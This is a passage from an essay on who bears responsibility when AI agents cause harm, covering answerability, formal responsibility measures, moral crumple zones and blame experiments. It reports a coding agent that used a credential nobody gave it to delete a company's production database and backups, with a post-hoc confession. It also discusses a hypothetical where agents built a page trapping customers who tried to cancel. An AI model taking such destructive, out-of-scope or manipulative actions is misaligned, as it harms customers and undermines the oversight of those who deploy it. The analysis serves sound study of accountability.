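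Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, build a theory around this distinction between being blameworthy, which means being a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment, and being answerable, which means being open to a demand for one's reasons. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of e-mails and meeting requests an hour. Over a week, the agent declines so many meeting requests that it cuts off a student from supervision. She didn't see the individual refusals and couldn't have, since reading them all would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Baum and colleagues say the question is whether her instructions were adequate to her role and whether she checked the results often enough for the risks involved.

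She can give two kinds of good answer, a justification or an excuse. She has a justification if nothing went wrong, perhaps because the refused meetings mattered less than what displaced them. She has an excuse if something went wrong but it would be unfair to blame her, for example because she couldn't reasonably have known that her instructions were incomplete. If she has neither, she may be blamed.

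The founders would struggle to justify the page, because they would have to tell a woman who tried to cancel that it was right to keep charging her. They have a stronger case for being excused, since neither of them knew the page existed, but she could ask why they didn't know. An honest reply would be that they had set things up so that they wouldn't have to check the agents' changes. That may be a good reason when the agents are changing the colour of a button, but it is a poor one when they are changing how customers cancel.

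Baum and colleagues call this answerability "strict" because it holds regardless of fault. The person owes an answer because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The founders would therefore still owe an answer if they took every reasonable precaution and the agents chose a harmful course of action anyway. Matthias's argument doesn't apply to strict answerability, which doesn't require control over the particular outcome.

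Crane's conduct after the deletion is a fair example. Aquino reports that Crane published an account thirty hours later, while still working to restore service. His customers got an explanation and an attempt at repair without having to settle how much was his fault. He wrote that the agent "took down a small business", which describes what happened, but a full answer would also explain why the agent could reach that token.

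People may be able to take on this kind of responsibility simply by saying so. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That seems wrong about blame, since nobody becomes guilty by volunteering. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, argued more modestly in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) that people can make themselves *answerable*, before or after the harm, much as they can give consent by saying "yes". If a founder tells the clinic manager "ask me, this one is mine", the manager can hold the founder to it.

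If answerability is voluntary, the wrong people may volunteer. A conscientious employee might step forward while both founders keep quiet, and become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues avoid this by deriving the duty to answer from a role, so whoever deploys an agent owes answers whether or not they promised any. On this view, the founders also have a duty not to deploy a system until it can be overseen properly, which is close to one side of Matthias's dilemma.

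Answerability also solves only part of the original problem. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four, concerning culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is roughly the duty to prevent harm. A frank conversation with the manager would help a lot with moral accountability, but it wouldn't make anyone culpable, and there may be no one who is guilty.

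### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs thinks people worry too much about responsibility gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?* (2022), he argues that those who believe in gaps haven't made clear when they occur, or why we should mind if they do. The clinic case fits the first point, because it looked like a gap until we asked what the founders could have written on Monday.

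On the second point, blame isn't the only thing that makes people careful, which partly answers the common fear that they will be careless without it. A company that has to refund every clinic has a reason to inspect its cancellation page even if its founders aren't morally to blame. I find this persuasive for financial losses, but less so for harms that are hard to price or that victims never discover. The manager noticed the charges only because her clinic had closed. A clinic that gave up cancelling on the third screen and remained a customer would have no refund to ask for, and the founders' own sense that they would be at fault might then be the only check left.

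Incentives also complicate Königs's optimism. If an agent's unpredictability excuses the people who use it, they have a reason to seek it out. The profit dial in Köbis's experiments had much the same appeal. A founder who would never order a deceptive page might be happy for an agent to produce one, and a general belief in responsibility gaps would make that easier.

John Danaher goes further than Königs and argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices leave the chooser with a moral burden whatever they do. If the scheduling software has one appointment left for two patients with equally urgent needs, a receptionist who picks between them may feel for years that she wronged one of them. Handing the choice to a machine could spare her that guilt, which seems to benefit no one.

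The cancellation page involved no tragic conflict between two duties. The founders wanted more revenue, and there were honest ways to get it. Even in the receptionist's case, the relief goes to the person who would otherwise choose, while the patient who loses the appointment might prefer to have someone to argue with. Danaher's argument works best where the people affected have agreed in advance to let a machine decide, and the clinics had not agreed to that.

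### Could the agent be responsible?

In one sense the agent comes closer to meeting the two conditions than anyone else. It chose the page from several options and had the usage records in front of it. If someone had asked whether the page would make it harder for clinics to leave, the agent could have said yes. A philosopher who cares only about whether a system responds to reasons might think this goes some way toward making the agent responsible.

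An essay from SIGAI, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, rejects that line of thought. It calls applying the moral term "autonomy" to machines a category error. The version republished by AIhub argues that mistaking functional independence for moral agency gives people "a linguistic mechanism for deflecting responsibility". A thermostat works without supervision, and nobody considers it a moral agent. The essay is right that working alone isn't enough for moral agency. But that doesn't prove that no artificial system could have it, and the clinic agents did far more choosing than a thermostat does.

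*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a review of philosophical concerns about AI agents, draws a distinction that is more useful here. A system can have technical autonomy, meaning it carries out many steps by itself, but lack decisional autonomy because a person still makes the choice. The clinic agents had both. But the founders gave them decisional autonomy and could have withheld it without reducing their technical autonomy, so its presence is better evidence about the founders than about the agents' moral standing.

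It is also unclear what blaming an agent would achieve. When the manager blames a founder, she expects him to see what he did from her side and to feel bad about it. An agent can produce an excellent apology, but she would have no good reason to think it understood or felt any of it. Punishing an agent is also difficult, since it has nothing to lose. Restricting its permissions or retraining the model may be sensible, but these are ways to fix a fault, as one would with any machine. It is also unclear what should be punished, since the same model serves many other companies whose agents never touched a cancellation page.

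None of this rules out holding future systems responsible, particularly if there were good evidence that they could suffer or care about what they had done. A legislature could also give agents their own money to compensate people. This form of liability would help compensate the manager, but it would leave open whether the agent deserved blame.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that people will feel the strongest pull towards treating an agent as responsible when it has no identifiable maker, or when it comes from a loose collective of programmers, none of whom knew how anyone would use it. The clinic agents, by contrast, have a known operator, which has a contract with the clinic and has been paid for two months.

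### What the experts agreed on

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that of the 29 who answered, 55% agreed, another 17% agreed strongly, 17% disagreed to some degree, and 10% were neutral.

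Many of those who agreed worried that people would use agents as an excuse. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to evade responsibility, with the result that "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily.ai, called the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University disagreed that governance must fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would avoid that approach for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others.

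The 72% is weaker evidence about moral responsibility than it looks. The statement predicts that a kind of governance will fail, and someone could agree with it while believing, as Matthias did, that no one is morally responsible for some harms. Someone else could disagree because they think a company should plan for agents that make decisions so that it can limit them. The clinic founders' mistake was arguably that they didn't plan for this. They treated the agents as a tool for carrying out an instruction when the agents were making decisions.

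Managers have been less careful with the language. BCG reports that 69% of executives surveyed by the same two organisations thought managers would need new methods for "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions". This wording implies that the AI itself is to be held accountable. Executives who agreed may have meant only that their managers need new methods, but a founder who took the sentence literally would make the agent accountable to the clinic.

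The panel's organisers recommend that companies name a human accountable for every decision. They also recommend governing "the system, not the agent", so that developers, the deploying company and the people who set the scope all share responsibility. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations conflict, and that a company will find it much easier to name someone than to govern a system. I think both can be right if the named person has to answer for the decision but isn't assumed to be to blame for it. For example, the founder who replies to the manager may have to explain that much of the fault lies elsewhere.

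One danger of sharing responsibility is that each party may end up with too little of it. A 2026 paper in *Digital Society*, as summarised by SmarterArticles, uses the term "responsibility cascade" for the way people's moral responsibility shrinks with each step of an agent's workflow. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls a similar idea responsibility evaporation. In lecture slides on Floridi's idea, Giessler (2026) describes everyone as responsible, "just not enough": the user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the system but didn't choose the act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour.

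Baum and colleagues see an abundance of responsibility among the same parties where Floridi sees a shortage. The difference comes from treating responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that each party has less of it as more parties share it. Answerability doesn't work like that, since the founders must explain their instruction just as fully when the tool provider also has to explain its settings. Blame doesn't obviously work like that either. If two people each carelessly leave a gate open and the dog gets out, neither was less careless because the other was careless too. Compensation does have to be divided, because the manager should get her two months of charges back only once, and somebody has to work out how much each party pays.

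## How blame can be divided among founders, tool makers and others

Dividing blame usually starts with what lawyers call the "but for" test, which says that someone caused a harm if it wouldn't have happened but for what they did. The test works well when one driver hits one parked car, but badly when several parties could each have prevented the harm. The clinic manager would have avoided the charges if the founders had added a sentence about customers, if the employee had refused the page, or if the tool provider had made its agents ask before changing anything to do with billing. The test counts all three parties as causes but doesn't rank them.

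The test can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose instead that the company has three approvers, a release needs two approvals, and all three approve the cancellation page. Each approver can truthfully say that the other two approvals were enough. Under the test, no individual approver caused the release, although all three approved it.

### Counting the changes

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve the approvers' problem by loosening the test. On their definition, an act can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it once a few other things had been different. The more things would have to be different, the less responsible the party is:

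degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's act decisive. An act that isn't a cause scores 0. If the release needs two approvals and gets three, one other approver would have to refuse before any one person's approval mattered, so k is 1 and each approver's responsibility is 1/2. If the release needs all three, any approver could have stopped it alone, so k is 0 and each approver's responsibility is 1.

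The definition also excludes people whose act came too late to matter. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, so Billy scores 0, even though his rock would otherwise have broken it. If the cancellation page goes live as soon as two people approve it, the third approver is in Billy's position. Someone therefore has to decide how to describe the release before applying the formula, and the approvers will probably disagree about that.

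The scores add up to 1.5 when the release needs two approvals and to 3 when it needs three, so they aren't shares of a total and don't show how to split a refund. Courts have their own rules for that, and Chockler and Halpern note that American law sometimes lets a victim collect the whole sum from one wrongdoer.

A company could even use the formula to make everyone look less responsible without anyone being more careful. If ten people approve a release that needs two approvals, eight of them would have to refuse before one person's approval mattered, so each scores 1/9. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

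Even so, the formula matches people's intuitions fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the formula was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how participants assigned responsibility within a group. These experiments are evidence about how people assign responsibility, which may differ from how they should assign it.

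### What each party knew

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility a party should have expected before acting. To calculate it, they take each situation the party thought possible, multiply its probability by the party's responsibility in that situation, and add up the results.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each marksman thought there was a one in ten chance that he would be the killer, so each has a blame of 1/10.

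Suppose one of the three approvers thinks there is a 70% chance that the cancellation page is harmless, a 20% chance that it will trap clinics and that both colleagues will approve it, and a 10% chance that it will trap clinics and that only one colleague will approve it. If the page traps clinics, her responsibility is 1/2 if both colleagues approved it and 1 if only one did, because her approval was then decisive. Her blame for approving it is therefore 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.2.

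A colleague who never opened the page and assumed it was harmless would have a blame of 0, which rewards not looking. Chockler and Halpern answer that the calculation can use what a party should have known. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. He has no blame if judged by his own beliefs, but a lot if he should have read the literature. So the formula can't settle whether the founders were negligent, because that judgment is one of its inputs.

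### How much the person added

Founders designing an approval process want to know in advance how much a person's involvement will matter. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, criticise the 1/(k + 1) approach because it assesses one known set of actions after the fact. Their measure averages over all the decisions a person and a machine will make together.

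It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a result that is certain has none. If Z is the action finally taken and Y is the machine's output, the person's responsibility is

H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

or the share of the uncertainty about the final action that is left once we know what the machine recommended. In the general version, Y covers everything the machine observed, inferred and chose. A score of 0 means that the machine's output completely determines the action, while 1 means that it tells us nothing about the action.

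Suppose the agents recommend "ship" and "hold" equally often, and a founder overrides 2% of each. The final decisions are also evenly split, so H(Z) is one bit. Given the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98, or about 0.14 bits, so the founder scores about 0.14. A founder who overrides 20% of each scores about 0.72.

The score's main flaw is that it doesn't distinguish informed agreement from automatic approval. A founder who studies each recommendation for an hour and agrees with 98% of them scores the same 0.14 as one who approves them unread and occasionally rejects one by mistake. Overriding the agents doesn't always reflect thought either. A founder who ignores them and tosses a coin scores the maximum of 1. One who always does the opposite of what the agents recommend scores 0, because the recommendation is enough to predict the decision.

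The score also depends on how varied the recommendations are. Agents that propose their own work may recommend shipping nearly every time. If they always do, the founder who overrides 2% of recommendations scores 1, because all the variation in the final decisions comes from the founder. A company that reported this score as proof of human control would be technically correct, even though nearly every proposed release went out as the agents recommended.

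Douer and Meyer designed the measure to test claims that a person is meaningfully in control, and it is more useful for that purpose. In their worked example, a weapon classifies targets and an operator makes the final choice. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, even a perfectly rational operator's responsibility fell below 20%. It made no difference whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only abort it. A low score may therefore mean that a person is sensibly relying on a more accurate machine, but it undermines any claim that they are really making the decisions.

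The score rises again when the person and the machine weigh outcomes differently. In one of their examples, the machine was three times as capable as the operator. The operator's responsibility was under 10% when the two weighed mistakes similarly, but 40% to 50% when their thresholds for attacking differed more than tenfold. Something similar should hold at the clinic company. Even if the agents predict retention better than the founders, founders who care about goodwill have good reason to overrule agents that give it no weight.

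All these calculations assume that the person and the machine behave consistently over time. A company that changes its model every few months may never collect a long enough record to calculate the score properly.

### Following the decision downstream

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a rule for where to look for responsibility along a chain of companies, which neither formula covers. The rule comes from Promise Theory, a framework for systems of independent parts in which no part can make promises on behalf of another. For example, someone who throws a ball can't promise that it will be caught, because that is up to the catcher. Under Burgess's "downstream principle", whoever receives something is therefore responsible for accepting it and for what they do with it.

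Responsibility for an AI agent is divided among several parties. The model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt. The agent software is responsible for acting on that response, since it could have rejected the response, and outside tools are responsible for which requests they allow. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. People who accept a supplier's terms and conditions generally take on the risk of using the product, except for serious bugs.

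This is a useful reply to a founder who says "the model told us to", because nobody had to do what the model suggested. But Burgess also gives end users the final responsibility for choosing to use the service, and in the clinic case the end user is the manager. She chose the scheduling software, but she had also tried to cancel it. The principle is fair only to people who can refuse what they are offered, and the cancellation page made it hard for her to refuse.

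It also gives responsibilities to the model and the agent software, which can't pay or answer for anything. Burgess expects agents to be treated first as artefacts, then like minors, and only later as responsible individuals. For now, someone else has to take on their share of responsibility, most obviously the owner. Burgess accepts that evidence of negligence could change how responsibility is divided, and thinks a compromise among several parties is more likely than one party taking all the blame.

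### What happened to PocketOS

The loss of production data at PocketOS, the car rental platform from the previous section, is a good test of all three approaches because several companies were involved and two of them have explained their actions. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. The coding agent came from Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the product for testing. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud host.

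Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the storage volume to fix the mismatch in its credentials. The token it used was made for managing web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The request took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which were on the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old, so the rental firms that use its software had no record of bookings for customers who arrived on Saturday morning.

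When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats this reply as a written confession, but I wouldn't give it much weight as evidence of the cause, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to a question that invited a confession.

Railway restored the data. Its founder, Jake Cooper, said in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) that his team did so within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. He blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token and called an old part of Railway's interface, which deleted data immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gave Railway's longer reply, explaining that its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion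 and that the company has now added the same delay for requests sent by software.

Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but admits that the process didn't make it obvious which to pick. Both could be largely right. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, while the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which projects a token can reach. A token for managing a live site's domains would probably have had to reach the live project anyway.

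| Party | What it could have done | Would that have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the operator | Kept the token where the agent couldn't read it; kept a recent copy of the data with another company | Removing the token would have been, unless the agent found another; a separate copy would have made the loss much smaller |
| Cursor, the tool provider | Made the agent wait for a person's approval before any deletion | Yes, if the person read the request |
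| Anthropic, the model provider | Trained the model to stop and ask instead of using a credential nobody had given it | Yes, if the training held on this occasion |
| Railway, the cloud host | Delayed the deletion; offered tokens limited to one kind of action; restored the data sooner | The delay would have been; a restoration on Friday would have spared the rental firms most of Saturday's trouble |

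### Who was to blame for the lost data

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for each of these four parties, because each could have prevented the deletion or its worst effects alone (k = 0). Scores of 1 are usual when an accident gets through several layers of protection, because every layer has to fail. The scores would be lower only if some of the failures had been interchangeable. For example, if PocketOS had stored two such tokens in different files, and the agent would have used either, leaving each one there would score 1/2.

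*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal, since people tend to pick out the unusual event as the cause. Abdelwahab's defence partly follows this reasoning. Railway's interface treated the agent's request like any other with a valid token, so the agent was the unusual part. But immediate deletion was unusual by the standard of Railway's own dashboard. Crane also reports that Cooper first reacted by saying this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

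Blame is easier to divide by what each party knew. Crane says he had no idea the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had known. Railway knew how its tokens worked and that software could delete a volume immediately. It also warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane says Railway was promoting a way to connect AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion. But the warning also counts against PocketOS, which could have read it, and keeping a backup elsewhere was standard advice long before AI agents existed.

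Railway could reply that it had no reason to expect this from PocketOS in particular. The strength of that reply depends on which outcome we blame Railway for. Suppose a host has 20,000 customers, and each year one in 10,000 lets an agent delete its live database. In a given year, the chance that a particular customer does so is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does is about 86%. By Chockler and Halpern's formula, the host has almost no blame for the deletion at PocketOS, but a great deal for the fact that some customer's database was deleted. The second judgment seems fairer to me, because a host chooses one set of deletion rules for all its customers.

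Experiments can test some of these "but for" claims. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, along with a matched version of each that removed only the hazard blamed in the report. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the hazard was present and in at most 1% when it was absent.

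The 1% is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues built the matched versions so that even a reckless agent couldn't cause the harm. They also removed only one cause at a time, so if a disaster needed both a powerful token and a missing confirmation step, a report blaming either one could pass the test. The 18% to 33% is more informative, because in most of these runs the agents met a known hazard and did no harm, whereas Crane wrote that the vendors' failures had made the deletion "inevitable". The model's behaviour does matter, so the danger in Railway's interface doesn't by itself clear Anthropic of responsibility.

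Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, also found that both matter. They gave small open models risky tasks on nine kinds of database. With default settings, between 0% and 15% of trials ended in permanent loss depending on the database, and between 3.0% and 16.8% depending on the model. Much larger models may behave differently. But Kaya and colleagues also compare PocketOS with two earlier deletions, at SaaStr and DataTalks.Club. In all three, they find, the agent's instructions failed to stop it and a layer it couldn't reach saved the data. That puts more of the burden on whoever controls such layers. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which scores the PocketOS incident for insurance, would rate the controls higher only if the agent couldn't delete live data without independent approval and Railway kept the backups elsewhere.

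The downstream principle applies to both Railway and PocketOS. Railway received the request to delete the volume and could have refused or delayed it. PocketOS accepted Railway's hosting and Cursor's agent, and owned the agent's work. Each company can cite the principle against the other. The principle also counts against Crane's summary of the incident as a failure by Cursor, by Railway and of backup design, because that summary leaves out PocketOS, which chose all three.

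Douer and Meyer's measure gives Crane a score of 0 for the deletion, because nobody at PocketOS could intervene between the agent's choice and Railway's response. The score is accurate for Friday afternoon, but it leaves out the day someone stored the token, when PocketOS had full control.

I would put the largest share of the blame on Railway. It knew the most about the danger, and its remedy, the new delay, protected every customer at once and was in place within days. Railway also had a usable copy of the data the whole time. Crane alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, yet more than thirty hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS comes next, for the token and for having no recent copy elsewhere. Anthropic's share is the hardest to judge, because no developer can yet promise that a model will never misuse a credential, and it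 is unclear how rare misuse must be for a developer to have taken enough care.

Cursor's share of the blame depends on whether PocketOS had required approval for the agent's commands, which Crane doesn't say. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, so if they were on and failed, it deserves a good deal of blame. If PocketOS had turned approvals off to save time, much of that blame moves to PocketOS. Wang and colleagues found that none of the five models caused harm when a user had to confirm the action. An approval step at PocketOS would have been as effective only if the person approving had time to notice that the volume wasn't part of staging.

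## Being held responsible without the power or time to decide

An approver who has no time to notice a problem is still recorded as having approved the decision. An old principle in management theory, that responsibility should match authority, argues against putting people in this position. Henri Fayol, a French mining executive, included it in his general principles of management in 1916. The technology investor Tunguz quotes a stricter version from Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine*, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. Tunguz's example is an airline employee who can't change a passenger's flight because the computer system blocks the change, and whose manager can't change it either.

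### Power, time and reasons

A person responsible for a decision needs the power to change it and the ability to tell when they should. Someone without the power to refuse a release may see exactly what is wrong with it and still have to let it through. A person who has that power but lacks the time or knowledge to judge releases can't tell which ones to refuse. Someone with both power and time may still have no access to the agents' reasons. They would see the finished cancellation page, but not why the agents ranked it above the fix for double-booked appointments.

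At the clinic company, these shortfalls affect the founders, the employee and the agents differently.

| | Power to refuse | Time and knowledge to judge | Access to the reasons | Can answer to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Yes, over everything | Knows the business but has little time | Yes, by asking the agents or reading the logs | Yes |
| Employee | Over faults only | Knows the code, but has little time and no instruction to judge fairness | Sees the change, and perhaps the logs | Only with the founders' backing |
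| Agent told that it "owns" retention | Can decline or ask | Can read every usage record in minutes | Has the data, though its account of its own reasons may be unreliable | No |

The founders have authority but little capacity to use it, and the employee often has neither. The employee could delay a release that crashes, but refusing one that works would mean overruling the founders on how to keep customers. The agent has plenty of capacity but can't be held accountable for the result, since it can't face consequences. Telling the agent that it "owns" retention doesn't make it accountable, and may make things worse if the founders then stop checking its work.

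A lack of power and a lack of time also excuse people to different degrees. An employee who objected and lost the argument has a good excuse, while a founder who was too busy has a weaker one, because founders largely decide how they spend their time.

### Explaining a decision that a system made

Some bank staff already work in much the same position as the employee. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in their jobs: six doctors, five bank staff and five people in management settings, ranging from crew members at a restaurant-style chain to a recruiting director. The doctors could accept or reject the system's suggestions. At the banks, the system approved or refused loans and the staff had to explain the result to customers. Lee and colleagues call these staff "explainers-of-record".

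One banker said customers don't ask the system why it turned them down, because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." A loan officer had two customers in very similar situations, one of whom had referred the other. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could do little but apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to record an exception. These workers had enough time to deal with the customer, but they lacked the power to change the decision and didn't know the reasons behind it.

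The recruiting director's case was less clear-cut. He could reject the system's recommendation, but he would have to justify doing so to his team, while nobody had to justify following it. He said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending." An organisation chart that shows who can refuse a recommendation doesn't show this burden, which the clinic employee may also face.

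Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and only the five bank workers mainly had to defend decisions a system had made. Their trouble may come partly from banking, where staff were explaining head office's refusals long before AI. But SmarterArticles describes a field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić that found workers defending AI decisions in recruitment and biotechnology as well as banking. Having to justify the system's answers tended to push workers into going along with them, unless their conversations with those affected kept teaching them something new.

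At a three-person company, the employee may well be the one who answers when the clinic manager calls. They would then have to defend a page they didn't propose, when their approval had only confirmed that it was free of faults.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take most of the blame despite having had only limited power to prevent the failure. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system.

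Her earliest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core, and the tank the operators used as a guide stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, but chose not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

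In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, which put the aircraft into a stall. As the stall worsened, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

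In the third case, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Volvo's own automatic braking didn't work while that software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Eight days after the crash, a newspaper reported that the police chief thought Uber was probably not at fault, and the chief did not rule out charges against the driver.

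These operators made mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. But she argues that the last person to touch the system gets far more attention than the people who designed the control room, postponed the repairs or switched off the brakes. American aviation rules formalize this focus on the operator by giving the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft, although software controls it for most of a flight. Pilots now share control with the software, but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly."

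Elish hand-picked her cases and studied them largely through press coverage and official reports, so they show that crumple zones exist but not how often they form. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Patients' complaints of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the software error before the story became public. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident in which an operator appears to have had a chance to act.

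At the clinic company, the founders, rather than reporters, will probably investigate the complaint, and they will first find the employee's approval. They also have a reason to stop there, because looking further would mean examining their own instruction.

### Whom people blame when control is shared

Experiments with imaginary car crashes suggest that the founders' customers might stop there too. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans to read about cars with a main driver and a standby driver who was supposed to correct any errors. Either driver could be a person or the car. In the most relevant stories, the main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, the standby driver fails to step in, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, on a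 100-point scale. The table gives the combined ratings from one of the studies, which had 779 participants and also included cars with a single driver.

| Who was driving | Rating of the person | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76 | 36 |
| Person, with the car on standby | 73 | 49 |
| Car, with a person on standby | 70 | 60 |
| Car alone | 33 | 76 |

When the person in a self-driving car was on standby rather than just a passenger, their blame rating rose from 33 to 70, and the rating for the car or its maker fell from 76 to 60. The standby driver received nearly as much blame as someone driving an ordinary car. A company that adds a human to review its agents' work might shift blame in the same way, even if the reviewer never catches a mistake.

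The reduction seems to come from having a human involved rather than just a second driver. In another study, with 786 participants, a car that failed to swerve scored about 68 when the standby driver was a machine but 57 when it was a person. Participants rated the two kinds of driver as equally competent, which counts against an explanation Awad and colleagues considered, that people were making allowances for a less competent machine.

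People don't always blame machines less, though. When only the standby made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the main driver would have missed, participants blamed a machine about as much as a person. It also didn't matter who was driving when the choice was between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. So how much outsiders blame the employee depends on what they think the job was. If they think the employee should have caught an unfair page, they will see two mistakes and probably blame the employee more than the agents. If they know the job was only to look for faults, they may see just one mistake, made by someone else.

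Awad's stories didn't specify whether the human could realistically have prevented the death. To test whether that matters, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recruited 250 people for *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022). In each version of their story, the car drives itself for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Some drivers had been paying attention, some had been looking for a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen, and some had let their minds wander to dinner or a holiday.

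Participants realised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over. They still held the driver far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer, and their view of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they assigned to the driver. Whether the driver had chosen the distraction also made no clear difference. Beckers and colleagues compare this with a principle from Frank Flemisch and co-authors that a person's responsibility shouldn't exceed their ability to control the outcome. By that standard, the participants assigned the drivers too much responsibility.

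Many participants justified their ratings by saying the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have known what it required. That reasoning would be unfair to the clinic employee, who didn't choose to work with agents, but it applies quite well to the founders.

Both teams used short written stories about crashes, and 201 of Beckers's 250 participants had never or only rarely driven a partly automated car. Customers might judge a billing complaint differently, and Awad and colleagues only conjectured that the pattern would extend to other kinds of work. Still, in both sets of experiments, as in Elish's cases, a person who could have intervened in theory gets most of the blame, and explaining that they couldn't in practice may not help them much.

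### The responsibility vacuum

Elish's pilots had to act within minutes, whereas someone who reviews agents' code has the whole working day but may have far more changes than they can review in that time. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) model this problem in *The Responsibility Vacuum* and apply their model to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, such as releasing code or making a payment.

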